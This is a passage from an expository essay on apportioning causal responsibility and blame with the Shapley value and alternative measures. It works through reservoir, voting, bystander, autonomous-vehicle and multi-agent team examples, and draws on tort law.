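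Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) defend this way of counting in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*. They argue that a cause that can become critical in many ways depends less on other events and so has more influence. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) compares two states of a computer system in an extreme example. One becomes critical through a single set of three changes, and the other through hundreds of sets of four. A measure based only on the size of the smallest set ranks the first state higher, while the Shapley value ranks the second higher.

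### Are the axioms plausible for responsibility?

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions. Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, has three axioms, one of which does two jobs. Separating those two jobs gives four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the value of the whole set of players.
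- *Symmetry*: players who add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if one adds two characteristic functions together, each player's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

All four are attractive for dividing money. For responsibility, efficiency is the hardest to defend, because it is not clear that responsibility has a fixed total as a bill does. Each of the hundred voters could have changed the 100–99 result alone, just as the lone voter could, and gets a hundredth of the lone voter's share only because there were others. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a delicious stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, where nobody can say how much is due to the carrots. They think Cooper would reject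 efficiency in such cases.

The law doesn't always divide the total either. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to get some of the money back from the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that the rule reflects considerations other than blame, and that degrees of blame are likely to matter when the wrongdoers settle among themselves. That seems right, and it suggests that efficiency belongs in the settlement between wrongdoers, where there is a fixed sum to divide.

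Symmetry is acceptable for causal responsibility, as long as one remembers that the characteristic function records only the outcome each combination of causes would produce. B's release and the rain add the same amount of water, so they get the same share, although only the release was someone's decision. The 900 pounds and the 100 pounds of garbage on the porch also get 1/2 each, because the porch would have held if either had been missing. Intentions and effort affect the shares only if the characteristic function includes them.

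The null player condition can produce odd comparisons, even though it seems indisputable. In the earlier river example, two companies dumped 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant, and 80 kilograms would kill the fish. The smaller polluter adds nothing to any set, so its share is 0. If a third company dumps 30 kilograms, the two smaller polluters could have killed the fish together, and the 60-kilogram company is no longer a null player. Its share of responsibility rises to 1/6 because another company also polluted the river.

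Additivity works well for damages. Suppose the flood costs the town a million dollars, and a bridge worth another million collapses only if all four units arrive. Each event's share is a quarter of each million, or half a million in total. It is less clear that a person is twice as much to blame for a single decision because it contributed to two harms.

Additivity also takes us outside the cases we wanted to judge, because v is always 0 or 1 for a single harm, but the sum of two such functions can be 2. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that axioms can single out a value using yes-or-no games alone. Additivity can be replaced by the condition that, for any two harms, a player's share in "at least one of them happens" plus its share in "both happen" equals the sum of its shares in the two separately. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms need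 only apply to the game being judged, the smaller games that use some of its players, and any game that results from adding and subtracting these, so someone judging the flood doesn't have to accept the axioms for unrelated games such as elections.

Friedenberg and Halpern use *strong monotonicity* instead of additivity. If a player contributes at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, that player's share must be at least as large in the first. This is easy to accept for responsibility, since it would be strange to become less responsible by making more of a difference. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together.

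In threshold cases like the reservoir, Chockler and Halpern's measure also satisfies symmetry and strong monotonicity, because an act that makes at least as much difference in every combination can't need more changes to become critical. By Young's theorem, the measure must then violate efficiency, as it does at the reservoir, where the total is 2. So the choice between the two measures in these cases depends on whether responsibility has a fixed total.

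### Acts or people as players

The shares also depend on what the players are. With the four events as players, A gets 1/2 in total. Suppose instead that the players are A, B and the rain, and that A brings both of her units when she joins.

| Order of joining | Units after each player joins | Who makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, rain | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, rain, B | 2, 3, 4 | Rain |
| B, A, rain | 1, 3, 4 | A |
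| B, rain, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| Rain, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| Rain, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A now gets 4/6 = 2/3, and B and the rain get 1/6 each. Nobody has released any more water.

The third of the four units added causes the flood, and A's share rises because her units are more likely to include it when they are added one right after the other. If her two units are separate players, they are equally likely to take any two of the four places in the order, so they include the third place half the time. If she is one player, her units are equally likely to take places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, so they include the third place two-thirds of the time.

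Merging doesn't always raise a share, because neighbouring pairs cover the middle of the queue more often than the ends.

| Units needed for a flood | A's share if her acts are separate players | A's share as one player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Splitting a player has similar effects. If Thursday's rain falls in two showers of half a unit each and every event is a player, each shower gets 3/20. The rain's total rises from 1/4 to 3/10, and each release's share drops from 1/4 to 7/30. Combining people also changes the shares. If A and B had planned the releases together and counted as one player, their three units would be enough for a flood without the rain, and the rain alone would not cause one. Together they would get 1, compared with 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 as separate people.

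The choice of players therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the shares it produces. If the question is how much of the flood is due to A, it makes sense to treat her as one player, because she controlled both releases and could have withheld both. Treating her acts as separate players is better if they were separate decisions in some relevant sense, for example if she opened the gate on Monday on her employer's orders and on Tuesday for her own purposes. For analysing computer systems, Baier and colleagues describe grouping a system's states into players by the components they belong to, so the person computing the shares doesn't choose the players.

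One can also divide responsibility in two stages, first among the people and then among each person's acts. A's 2/3 then splits into 1/3 for Monday and 1/3 for Tuesday. This gives each act a score without letting the number of acts affect A's total share, and it seems the best method when someone needs shares for both people and acts.

### The Banzhaf index

Some researchers use the Banzhaf index instead, as *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* notes. It ignores orders and treats every set of the other players as equally likely. A player's score is the fraction of those sets in which joining would change the outcome. At the reservoir, the other three events form eight sets, of which three contain exactly two events, so each event scores 3/8. The total is 3/2, so the index isn't efficient. But merging A's acts doesn't change her total score. As one player she makes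 the difference to three of the four sets that B and the rain can form, so she scores 3/4, the sum of her two acts' separate scores. (B's score does change, from 3/8 to 1/4.) The index gives stranger results for elections, where it assigns much more to voters whose candidate had votes to spare, the reverse of Chockler and Halpern's ranking. A voter in the 6–5 majority matters only if all five of the others have joined, which gives 1/32. A voter in the 11–0 landslide matters if exactly five of the other ten have joined, which gives 252/1024, or about 1/4. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a related measure by Datta and colleagues, roughly the probability that changing one feature of a case would change how a program classifies it. They reject it for blame because it would give each member of a large group of wrongdoers very little.

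### Rain on a broken dam

The plain Shapley value does not distinguish overdetermination from pre-emption. Suppose again that the dam breaks as soon as the third unit arrives. Any three of the four units would still have broken it, so the characteristic function is the same as before. The rain still gets 1/4 if the players are events and 1/6 if A and B are players, although the town had flooded the day before the rain fell. In the detailed model of the dam, the rain's degree of responsibility was 0.

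Suzy and Billy get 1/2 each for the same reason, and Baier and colleagues consider this a strength. They object that the argument clearing Billy supposes that his rock misses, which no agent chooses. In their comparison, two assassins shoot at the same person, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, and we would hold both responsible.

That argument is persuasive about blame, since the two assassins made the same choice. It is less persuasive about what each of them brought about, and it doesn't apply to the rain, since rain doesn't make choices.

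A modeller can exclude the rain by describing the outcome more narrowly. If v(S) is 1 only when the players in S would flood the town on Wednesday, the rain is a null player. All three releases are necessary, so each gets 1/3. If the players are people instead, A and B each get 1/2. But a narrow description also adds other causes. If a worker had opened a drain and delayed the flood from Tuesday to Wednesday, he would count as a cause of Wednesday's flood.

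### Blame for a group that could have coordinated

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to deal with the problem of the fishermen, each of whom has very little blameworthiness because he expects the rest to overfish. In their version there are 100 fishermen, and the fish die out if at least 10 overfish. Nobody can call any fisherman's belief unreasonable, since the others do overfish.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with what the group could have done. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit or installed sensors to monitor one another's catches. Modeling every such scheme in detail would be too complicated, so they represent each one by its cost and its result, which is a new set of probabilities for the situations that could arise. The cost includes the effort of coordinating and the expected cost of what the members then do.

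Let p be the probability of the bad outcome as things stand and p′ its probability under some scheme that group G could carry out. If the scheme would cost c more than carrying on as before, the group's blameworthiness relative to that scheme is

$$\max(0,\;p-p')\times\frac{N-\max(c,0)}{N}$$

and its overall blameworthiness is the largest value for any feasible scheme. This is the formula for individuals from the last section, with a joint scheme in place of a single alternative act, and N again determines how much costs excuse. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so expensive that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, it is high. A larger group is always at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, because the smaller group's schemes remain available.

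These numbers, one for each possible group, form a characteristic function. A member's blameworthiness is her Shapley value, and the members' shares add up to the whole group's blameworthiness, which may be less than 1.

In the worked example, a committee of seven needs at least four votes to pass a bill. Everyone would like it to pass, but members may have outside reasons to vote no, such as their constituents' opinions. Members 1 to 5 vote no and the bill fails. Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could put social pressure on the committee, at a cost of 100 each, and raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000.

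Friedenberg and Halpern report a blameworthiness of about 0.390 for the whole committee and 0.073 for member 1, values that correspond to N = 5,000. If member 1 votes no and nobody is pressured, the bill passes with probability 0.544. Pressure from all seven costs 700 and raises this probability to 0.998, so the committee's blameworthiness is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

Member 1's share is the average of what she adds when she joins the group first, second and so on. Member 2 has the same beliefs, except that changing her own vote would have cost her only 500.

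| Place in which she joins | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| Member 2 | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.120 |

If member 1 is first, her best option is to lobby the others alone and change her own vote. From third place on, enough people can lobby that changing her vote isn't worth 2,000, and she adds only some extra pressure. Changing member 2's vote is worthwhile up to fourth place, so her share is larger. The committee's total is the same for both, because the best scheme for all seven doesn't change their votes.

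The other members differ from member 1 in one respect each.

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Whole committee | The member's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Each lobbyist adds 3 points instead of 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Lobbying costs 150 each instead of 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start at 40 per cent instead of 60 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3's share is higher than member 1's, although the committee's total is lower, because a member's own vote matters more when lobbying is less effective. Member 6 voted for the bill but still gets some blame because she could have lobbied the others.

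Efficiency holds here only when all the shares are computed from one person's beliefs. By member 1's beliefs, the other six are interchangeable and get about 0.053 each, including anyone who voted yes. Member 6 gets 0.022 by her own beliefs. If we judge each of the first six members by her own beliefs, their blameworthiness adds up to 0.487, but this sum is not part of any single total. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the beliefs and costs to be those of one member or those that society considers reasonable. Only shares computed by a common standard could be used to divide a penalty.

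Under this method, each fisherman gets little more blame than before. Even if the whole group has blameworthiness 1, efficiency and symmetry together guarantee that a hundred fishermen in the same position get 1/100 each, and a thousand get 1/1000. Friedenberg and Halpern's original complaint was that each man had almost no blame for something the group had clearly done. Their method makes the individual shares add up to the group's blameworthiness, but each share is still very small.

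## Shares when later acts depend on earlier ones

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the acts could have come, although only one of those orders happened. A simpler rule adds the acts only in the order they occurred and assigns each a share equal to the difference it made.

At the reservoir, Agent A's releases raise the level to one unit on Monday and two on Tuesday. Two units don't flood the town, so A gets no share of the responsibility. B's release on Wednesday adds the third unit, which causes the flood, so B gets full responsibility. Thursday's rain gets no share because three units were already enough to flood the town.

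This method has some appeal because it considers only the order in which events actually happened. The shares always add up to the whole, since each is the difference between one total and the next. If the dam breaks on Wednesday, the rain rightly gets no share, whereas the plain Shapley value gives it one. B also answers for the choice B actually faced, which was whether to add water to a reservoir that already held two units.

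But a person's share then depends on when they acted. If B had gone first and A had released water on Tuesday and Wednesday, A would be responsible for the whole flood and B for none of it, although each released as much water as before. Anyone could fill the reservoir to just below the limit and have no share in the flood that followed. If two poisoners each gave half a lethal dose, only the later one would count as a killer. And if the flood had needed four units, all of it would be attributed to the rain and none to the people.

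The shares also depend on whether we add events or remove them. If we remove them in calendar order, removing Monday's release leaves three units, and the town still floods. Removing Tuesday's release as well leaves two units and the town stays dry, so Tuesday's release gets the full share. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it averages over every order, including each order's reverse.

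The rule counts only the immediate effect of each act. If B released water only because the reservoir was nearly full, Monday's release raised the level by one unit and also contributed to B's decision to release water.

### Harms that build on one another

In *Successive Joint Torts*, Jain describes a driver who injures a pedestrian and a doctor whose negligence then makes the injury worse. If we charge each of them for the harm added at their step, the driver pays for the original injury and the doctor for the aggravation. But the driver also contributed to the aggravation, since without the accident there would have been no injury to aggravate.

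Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, build a cooperative game from the potential damage of each group of wrongdoers. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, call this a sequential liability game when the wrongs come one after another. Suppose that each wrong makes the next harm possible. A group can then produce a given harm only if it contains the person who added that harm and everyone who came before. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the wrongdoers could join the group. The harm appears when the last person needed for it joins, and each of those needed is equally likely to be last, so they share liability for that harm equally.

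Suppose three successive wrongs add harms of 30, 60 and 90.

| Harm | First wrongdoer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Third, 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total, 180 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Charging each person only for the harm he or she added would give 30, 60 and 90, which is exactly the reverse.

Equal splitting recognises that the first wrong made the later ones possible, but it may go too far. The first wrongdoer pays half the total for a wrong that did a sixth of the harm by itself, whether or not she could have foreseen what followed. The third pays only a third of the harm he added. If nine people had gone before him, he would pay a tenth of it, so the more people have already done wrong, the less someone thinking of making the situation worse would have to pay.

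Dehez and Ferey call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. One natural objection is that a group pays more than the harm that would not have occurred without it. The third wrongdoer can then object to paying more than 90, and the second and third can object to paying more than 150 between them. Shares of 90, 60 and 30 pass this test, as do shares of 30, 60 and 90, and even charging the whole 180 to the first wrongdoer. Causation therefore limits the possible shares, but choosing among them requires some other basis.

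Dehez and Ferey base the weights in a *weighted* Shapley value on the degree of misconduct, and people split each harm in proportion to their weights. If the second wrongdoer was twice as careless as the other two, the shares become 72.50, 85 and 22.50. Ferey and Dehez argue that this method is the counterpart of the two-step process in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The calendar rule's shares of 30, 60 and 90 result when each later wrongdoer's weight becomes overwhelmingly larger than the earlier ones', as if being last were the worst kind of fault.

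*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the unweighted Shapley value is the unique best way to split compensation among the members of a cartel. This uniqueness requires that offenders with equal effects receive equal shares, a condition that weighting for misconduct violates by design.

Chains can also branch. *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law*, by Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, studies damage that spreads through several sequences of wrongs with a common origin. Suppose the driver does harm of 30, the doctor adds 60, and a thief who finds the pedestrian lying in the road takes 20. The harms added by the doctor and the thief didn't depend on each other, so each splits his own addition equally with the driver alone. The driver pays 30 + 30 + 10 = 70, the doctor 30 and the thief 10. Oishi and colleagues also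 give axioms for a second rule, the nucleolus, which makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible.

The method applies only if the later harm could not have occurred without the earlier wrongs. If Thursday had been dry, all three releases would have been necessary for the flood, and A would get 2/3 and B 1/3. Because it rained, no single release was necessary for the flood, so the method doesn't apply.

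### Who could have prevented the outcome, and when

A game tree can represent these dependencies directly. Each branching point is a decision by one of the players or a move by chance, and each path from the root to a tip is one way that events could go. If a player cannot tell two points apart, she has to choose the same act at both. Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility in such trees. A group has

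- *forward responsibility* if, from the start, its members had a joint strategy that would avoid the outcome whatever the other players and chance did;
- *strategic backward responsibility* if, at some point on the path that events actually took, its members could still have made sure of avoiding the outcome, given what they knew;
- *causal backward responsibility* if a different strategy would have avoided the outcome given the strategies that the others were following and the way the chance moves turned out, whether or not the members knew this.

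In each case, a group is responsible only if no smaller group within it has the same power. A set of players has the value 1 if it contains a responsible group, and the Shapley value then gives each player's share.

In one example, a road accident leaves three victims who will die without first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can save one victim and sees what the earlier bystanders did. The outcome in question is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders could ensure that everyone lived, but no two could, so each has a forward share of 1/4.

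Suppose the first and third bystanders help and the other two don't. One victim still needs help when the fourth arrives, so he could have prevented the death by himself. The second could not have been sure of preventing it, because even if she had helped, one victim would have depended on a later bystander. Baier and colleagues conclude that the fourth bystander bears the whole strategic responsibility.

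Their definition, however, gives a different answer. When the second bystander had to choose, the first had already helped, so she and the third could together have guaranteed that everyone lived. This makes them a responsible group too, and the shares are 2/3 for the fourth and 1/6 each for the second and third. The third bystander is partly responsible for the death even though he helped, because the second could not have guaranteed the result without him. This looks like an oversight in the example, but it also shows a weakness in deriving shares from groups.

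Causal responsibility doesn't have this problem. If the first and third bystanders would have helped in any case and the other two would never have helped, a change by either the second or the fourth would have saved the last victim. The second and fourth get 1/2 each.

| Situation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, before anyone arrives | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
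| Strategic, first and third help | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Causal, first and third help regardless | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, only the first helps, regardless | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal, only the first helps, but the fourth would have copied the third | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

In both of the last two rows, one person helps and three don't. But in the last row, the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had, so the third could have saved both remaining victims by helping one. This doubles his share to 2/3. That seems reasonable if he knew the fourth was watching him, but causal responsibility ignores knowledge, so his share is 2/3 even if he didn't know.

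It also requires deciding what each person would have done in situations that never arose, which the events themselves can't settle. In another example, guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 declines to shoot it, and guard 3 kills the prisoner with another gun. Guard 3 alone has strategic responsibility, because he could have spared the prisoner. If he would have shot whatever the others did, he alone has causal responsibility too. If he would have held back had guard 1 not loaded the gun, he and guard 1 get 1/2 each, so he could halve his causal share by convincing a court that this was the case.

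In Baier and colleagues' version of the bodyguard case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The assassin, an old friend, adds poison only because he has seen the antidote and wants the bodyguard to look important. Given what the other would do, neither man could have brought about the victim's death alone, so neither is responsible for the victim's survival by himself. Baier and colleagues count it as an advantage of their causal notion that it can clear the bodyguard in this way.

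But the two together could have killed the victim, if the bodyguard had left out the antidote and the assassin had added the poison anyway. They therefore form a responsible group, and the Shapley value gives each of them half the responsibility for the victim's survival. This restores much of the credit that the bodyguard was supposed to lose.

### When nobody, or more than one person, is responsible

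*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* bases responsibility only on whether an agent ever had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, and doesn't use groups or shares. There is a *responsibility gap* if nobody had such a strategy, and responsibility is *diffuse* if several people did.

Either result can occur in the reservoir example. Suppose everyone sees the earlier releases, and in some versions a third person, C, takes over Tuesday's release from A. The last column gives the strategic shares as Baier and colleagues define them.

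| Releases on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | Rain on Thursday | Who could have prevented the flood alone | Strategic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | Possible | A | A 1, B 0 |
| A, A, B | Impossible | A and B | 1/2 each |
| A, C, B | Possible | Nobody | 1/3 each |
| A, C, B | Impossible | A, B and C | 1/3 each |

In the original story, A could have prevented the flood by releasing nothing, because at most two units would then have reached the town. B could not have guaranteed a dry town on Wednesday, because the rain might still have brought the third unit. A is therefore the only responsible agent. If C makes Tuesday's release, no single person can prevent the flood, because the other two releases and the rain are enough. In the last row, the same people release the same water, but the flood now happens only if all of them do so, and each could therefore have prevented it.

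Each person's share is 1/3 whether none of the three could have prevented the flood alone (a gap) or each of them could have (diffusion). Dividing a fixed total hides this difference, which matters a good deal to the people concerned because only with a gap can each truthfully say that stopping would not have been enough.

Changing the procedure can remove responsibility gaps. Suppose an official can open a spillway after the rain has fallen and before the town floods. Whenever there is a flood, she could have prevented it by opening the spillway, so somebody is always responsible. But A still has the same opportunity on Monday, so responsibility is now diffuse.

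### When prevention is only likely

These definitions require certainty, which makes them very sensitive to small risks. B's strategic share is 1/2 if there is no chance of rain, but a one-in-a-million chance of rain reduces it to 0, because B could no longer have been sure of preventing the flood.

In their 2026 framework, Mu and Najib use probabilities instead. The value of a group is the probability of the harm if its members keep to their strategies while everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will crash if neither stops. Neither brakes, though braking would have stopped the first vehicle with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4.

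| Who keeps to the strategy of not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first vehicle | 0.6 |
| Only the second vehicle | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first vehicle raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. Its share is the average of these two increases, (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64. The second vehicle's share is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. The shares total 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash would still have had probability 0.12 if both had braked. If both brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0.

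Neither vehicle braked, but nobody would be responsible under Baier and colleagues' forward and strategic definitions, because braking could have failed. Mu and Najib's responsibility shares are clearly better in this case.

In this model, an agent's share rises with its ability to prevent the harm. A vehicle's share is p(2 − q)/2, where p is the probability that it could have stopped and q is the probability that the other vehicle could have. If the second vehicle had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and the first vehicle's would rise to 0.8, its full probability of stopping. This result is hard to accept if the second vehicle's owner had neglected the brakes for years. The model can account for the neglect only if it starts early enough to include the decision not to repair the brakes.

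Applied to the reservoir, the method gives B credit for being able to make a flood less likely. Let r be the probability of rain, and suppose A's strategy is to release both units and B's is to release one. The flood is then certain. If only A keeps to her strategy, the flood depends on the rain and has probability r. If only B does, A can keep the town dry. The shares are therefore

$$\text{A}: \frac{1+r}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{B}: \frac{1-r}{2}$$

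With r = 1/4, A gets 5/8 and B gets 3/8. The shares move smoothly from 1/2 each when rain is impossible to 1 and 0 when it is certain, so a one-in-a-million chance of rain no longer makes an important difference. The shares belong to the two strategies and stay the same whether or not it rains.

Mu and Najib also consider agents who know how responsibility will be shared and weigh their share against their expected reward. Because shares then influence what agents do, it matters whether an agent can raise its own share by behaving better.

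### Blame that rises when an agent does better

The Shapley value allows that. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that act over many steps. It assigns blame for each agent's whole *policy*, which determines how the agent acts in every state. It measures a team's performance by its expected return, the total reward the team can expect over time, with later rewards counting slightly less. The loss to divide is the best return the team could have had minus the return its actual policies give.

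The characteristic function assigns each group the amount by which the return would rise if its members switched to their best policies while everyone else kept theirs. The others may still act differently in response to the group, because only their policies are held fixed. The function also counts a person's earlier and later acts together, so an assassin's readiness to try again does not reduce their share of the blame.

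A method has *performance monotonicity* if an agent's blame never rises when the agent switches to a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return, with the others' policies fixed. The researchers prove that no method can have this property and also satisfy three other conditions: the blame adds up to the whole loss, agents who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame, and agents who contribute nothing get none.

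Their proof uses a game with a single step. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the team gets this reward:

| | Second agent plays 0 | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| First plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both play 0, the team gets nothing, a loss of 2 compared with the best result. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by playing 2, so they contribute equally and each must get blame of 1.

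If the first agent plays 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The reward is then 0.9 whatever the second agent does, so the second agent contributes nothing to the loss and must get no blame. The first agent must therefore get all 1.1 of the blame, even though it improved the result.

The first agent's half-measure reduced the total blame but took away the other agent's chance to put things right. Any rule that always distributes the whole loss must then assign the remaining loss to the first agent. The Shapley value meets the other three conditions, so it must violate performance monotonicity, and it gives exactly these figures here.

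The first agent would have avoided all blame by playing 2, but if it doesn't, it gets less blame for doing nothing than for taking the half-measure. This is a serious fault in a scheme of penalties, but less clearly a fault in a description of what happened, since after the half-measure only the first agent could have done better.

Performance monotonicity may also be too strong, because it applies even to policies with equal returns. Suppose the rain is certain and B releases one unit regardless. The town floods whether A releases one unit or two. If she releases one, she and B could each have prevented the flood alone, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If she releases two, only she could have prevented it, and she gets 1. Performance monotonicity rules out this increase because the second unit didn't change the result. But most people would probably accept that she is more responsible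 for the flood if she releases more of the water.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise. They call an agent *pivotal* if adding it to at least one group would increase what that group could recover. For every group that contains the agent, they take the loss that the group could have recovered and divide it equally among the group's pivotal members. The agent's blame is the sum of these amounts divided by the number of possible groups, leaving out the empty one. With n agents,

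$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in }S}$$

where Δ<sub>S</sub> is the loss that group S could have recovered. Agents who are not pivotal get 0. The researchers call this method *average participation*.

In the two-agent game, each agent's blame is (2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 if both play 0. If the first agent plays 1, it is the only pivotal agent and its blame is (1.1 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 0.73. Its blame now falls when it does better, as it should.

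This isn't guaranteed, though, because the method ensures performance monotonicity only when the change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal, and here the second agent stopped being pivotal. If the half-measure earned 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first agent's blame would rise from 1 to (1.9 + 1.9)/3 ≈ 1.27. In this game, the half-measure raises the first agent's blame unless it earns at least 0.5.

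Average participation also leaves part of the loss unassigned. The total blame is the average share of the loss that a group could have recovered, which is less than the whole loss unless every group, including each agent alone, could have recovered all of it. In the reservoir case, when rain is certain, A gets 2/3, B gets 0, and the other 1/3 is unassigned.

The shortfall is far worse when prevention requires many people. If ten marksmen fire live bullets that hit at the same moment, the prisoner would have survived only if all ten had held their fire. Only one of the 1,023 possible groups of marksmen could therefore have prevented the death, so the total blame is 1/1,023 and each man's share is less than 1/10,000. The method was meant to encourage good behaviour, but it gives these men almost no reason to act differently.

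An alternative, *marginal contribution*, does fully satisfy performance monotonicity. It blames each agent for as much of the loss as that agent could have recovered alone. The total blame can far exceed the loss, yet each of the ten marksmen gets none. Another method, *max-efficient rationality*, assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have recovered.

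All these methods evaluate a policy only by its results. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ignored a stop sign but could not have done anything else to avoid the crash. The other kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based on results alone assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. The researchers say they want to complement judgements based on rules, not replace them.

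### Two experiments with teams

The researchers tested performance monotonicity on an eight-by-eight grid, where two agents steer one figure towards a goal past squares that carry penalties. The first agent chooses the moves, sometimes badly. The second can override the first with a good move for a small penalty, and uses a model of the first agent to decide when to do so.

The second agent does best for the team when its model of its partner is correct, so performance monotonicity requires its blame to be lowest then. Average participation and marginal contribution both met this requirement. The Shapley value did not, and neither did the Banzhaf index, which equals the Shapley value when there are two agents. Under either of these, the second agent could have reduced its blame by acting on a false belief about its partner.

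The other experiment tested what happens when agents have to coordinate. Four agents, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each of four steps, the team gains a point if the combined weight of the agents choosing the lower level reaches a threshold, and loses a point otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level. The researchers set the threshold at 1, 7, 9 or 10, so that success takes at least one, two, three or four agents, respectively. These weights and thresholds imply the following totals, as multiples of the team's loss.

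| Method | One agent needed | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 5/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

Under marginal contribution, the team's total blame is four times its loss when any one agent could have put things right, and zero when two were needed. Under average participation, the total never exceeds the loss, but it drops quickly as the need for coordination grows. Only the Shapley value always accounts for the whole loss. It seems the best of the five for explaining a failure of coordination, though it would be a poor basis for rewards and penalties on the grid.

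Both experiments also covered cases in which the person assigning blame has only an estimate of the agents' policies. Applying the Shapley value directly to the estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose *Blackstone consistency*, which requires that an agent never get more blame under uncertainty than it would if its policy were known. It is named after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

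One can satisfy this requirement by giving each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would justify. Of the methods adjusted in this way, average participation stayed closest to its full-information values, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were fairly small. The researchers acknowledge a conflict between protecting agents from unfair blame, which this caution does, and giving them reasons to improve, which it weakens.

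## The share that falls to chance

Nobody decided that it would rain on Thursday, yet the rain supplied a quarter of the water in the reservoir. A measure that divides up the flood can treat luck of this kind in three ways:

- *As background.* The modeller fixes what chance did and divides the outcome among the agents alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues do this by allowing only agents' acts to be causes.
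- *As a player.* Chance gets a share by the same rule as everyone else.
- *As a remainder.* The agents get shares for what they added, and chance gets whatever is left.

The choice can change the agents' shares as well as chance's.

### Taking the rain as given

If the rain is background, the reservoir is certain to receive one unit on Thursday, and the town floods if people release at least two more. If the players are acts, the second release to join causes the flood. Each of the three releases comes second in a third of the orders, so A, with two releases, gets 2/3 and B, with one, gets 1/3.

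When only the agents are players, A gets 1 and B gets 0. A's two units and the rain are enough to flood the town without B. B's one unit and the rain make only two units, which is too few. B therefore adds nothing to any set of players.

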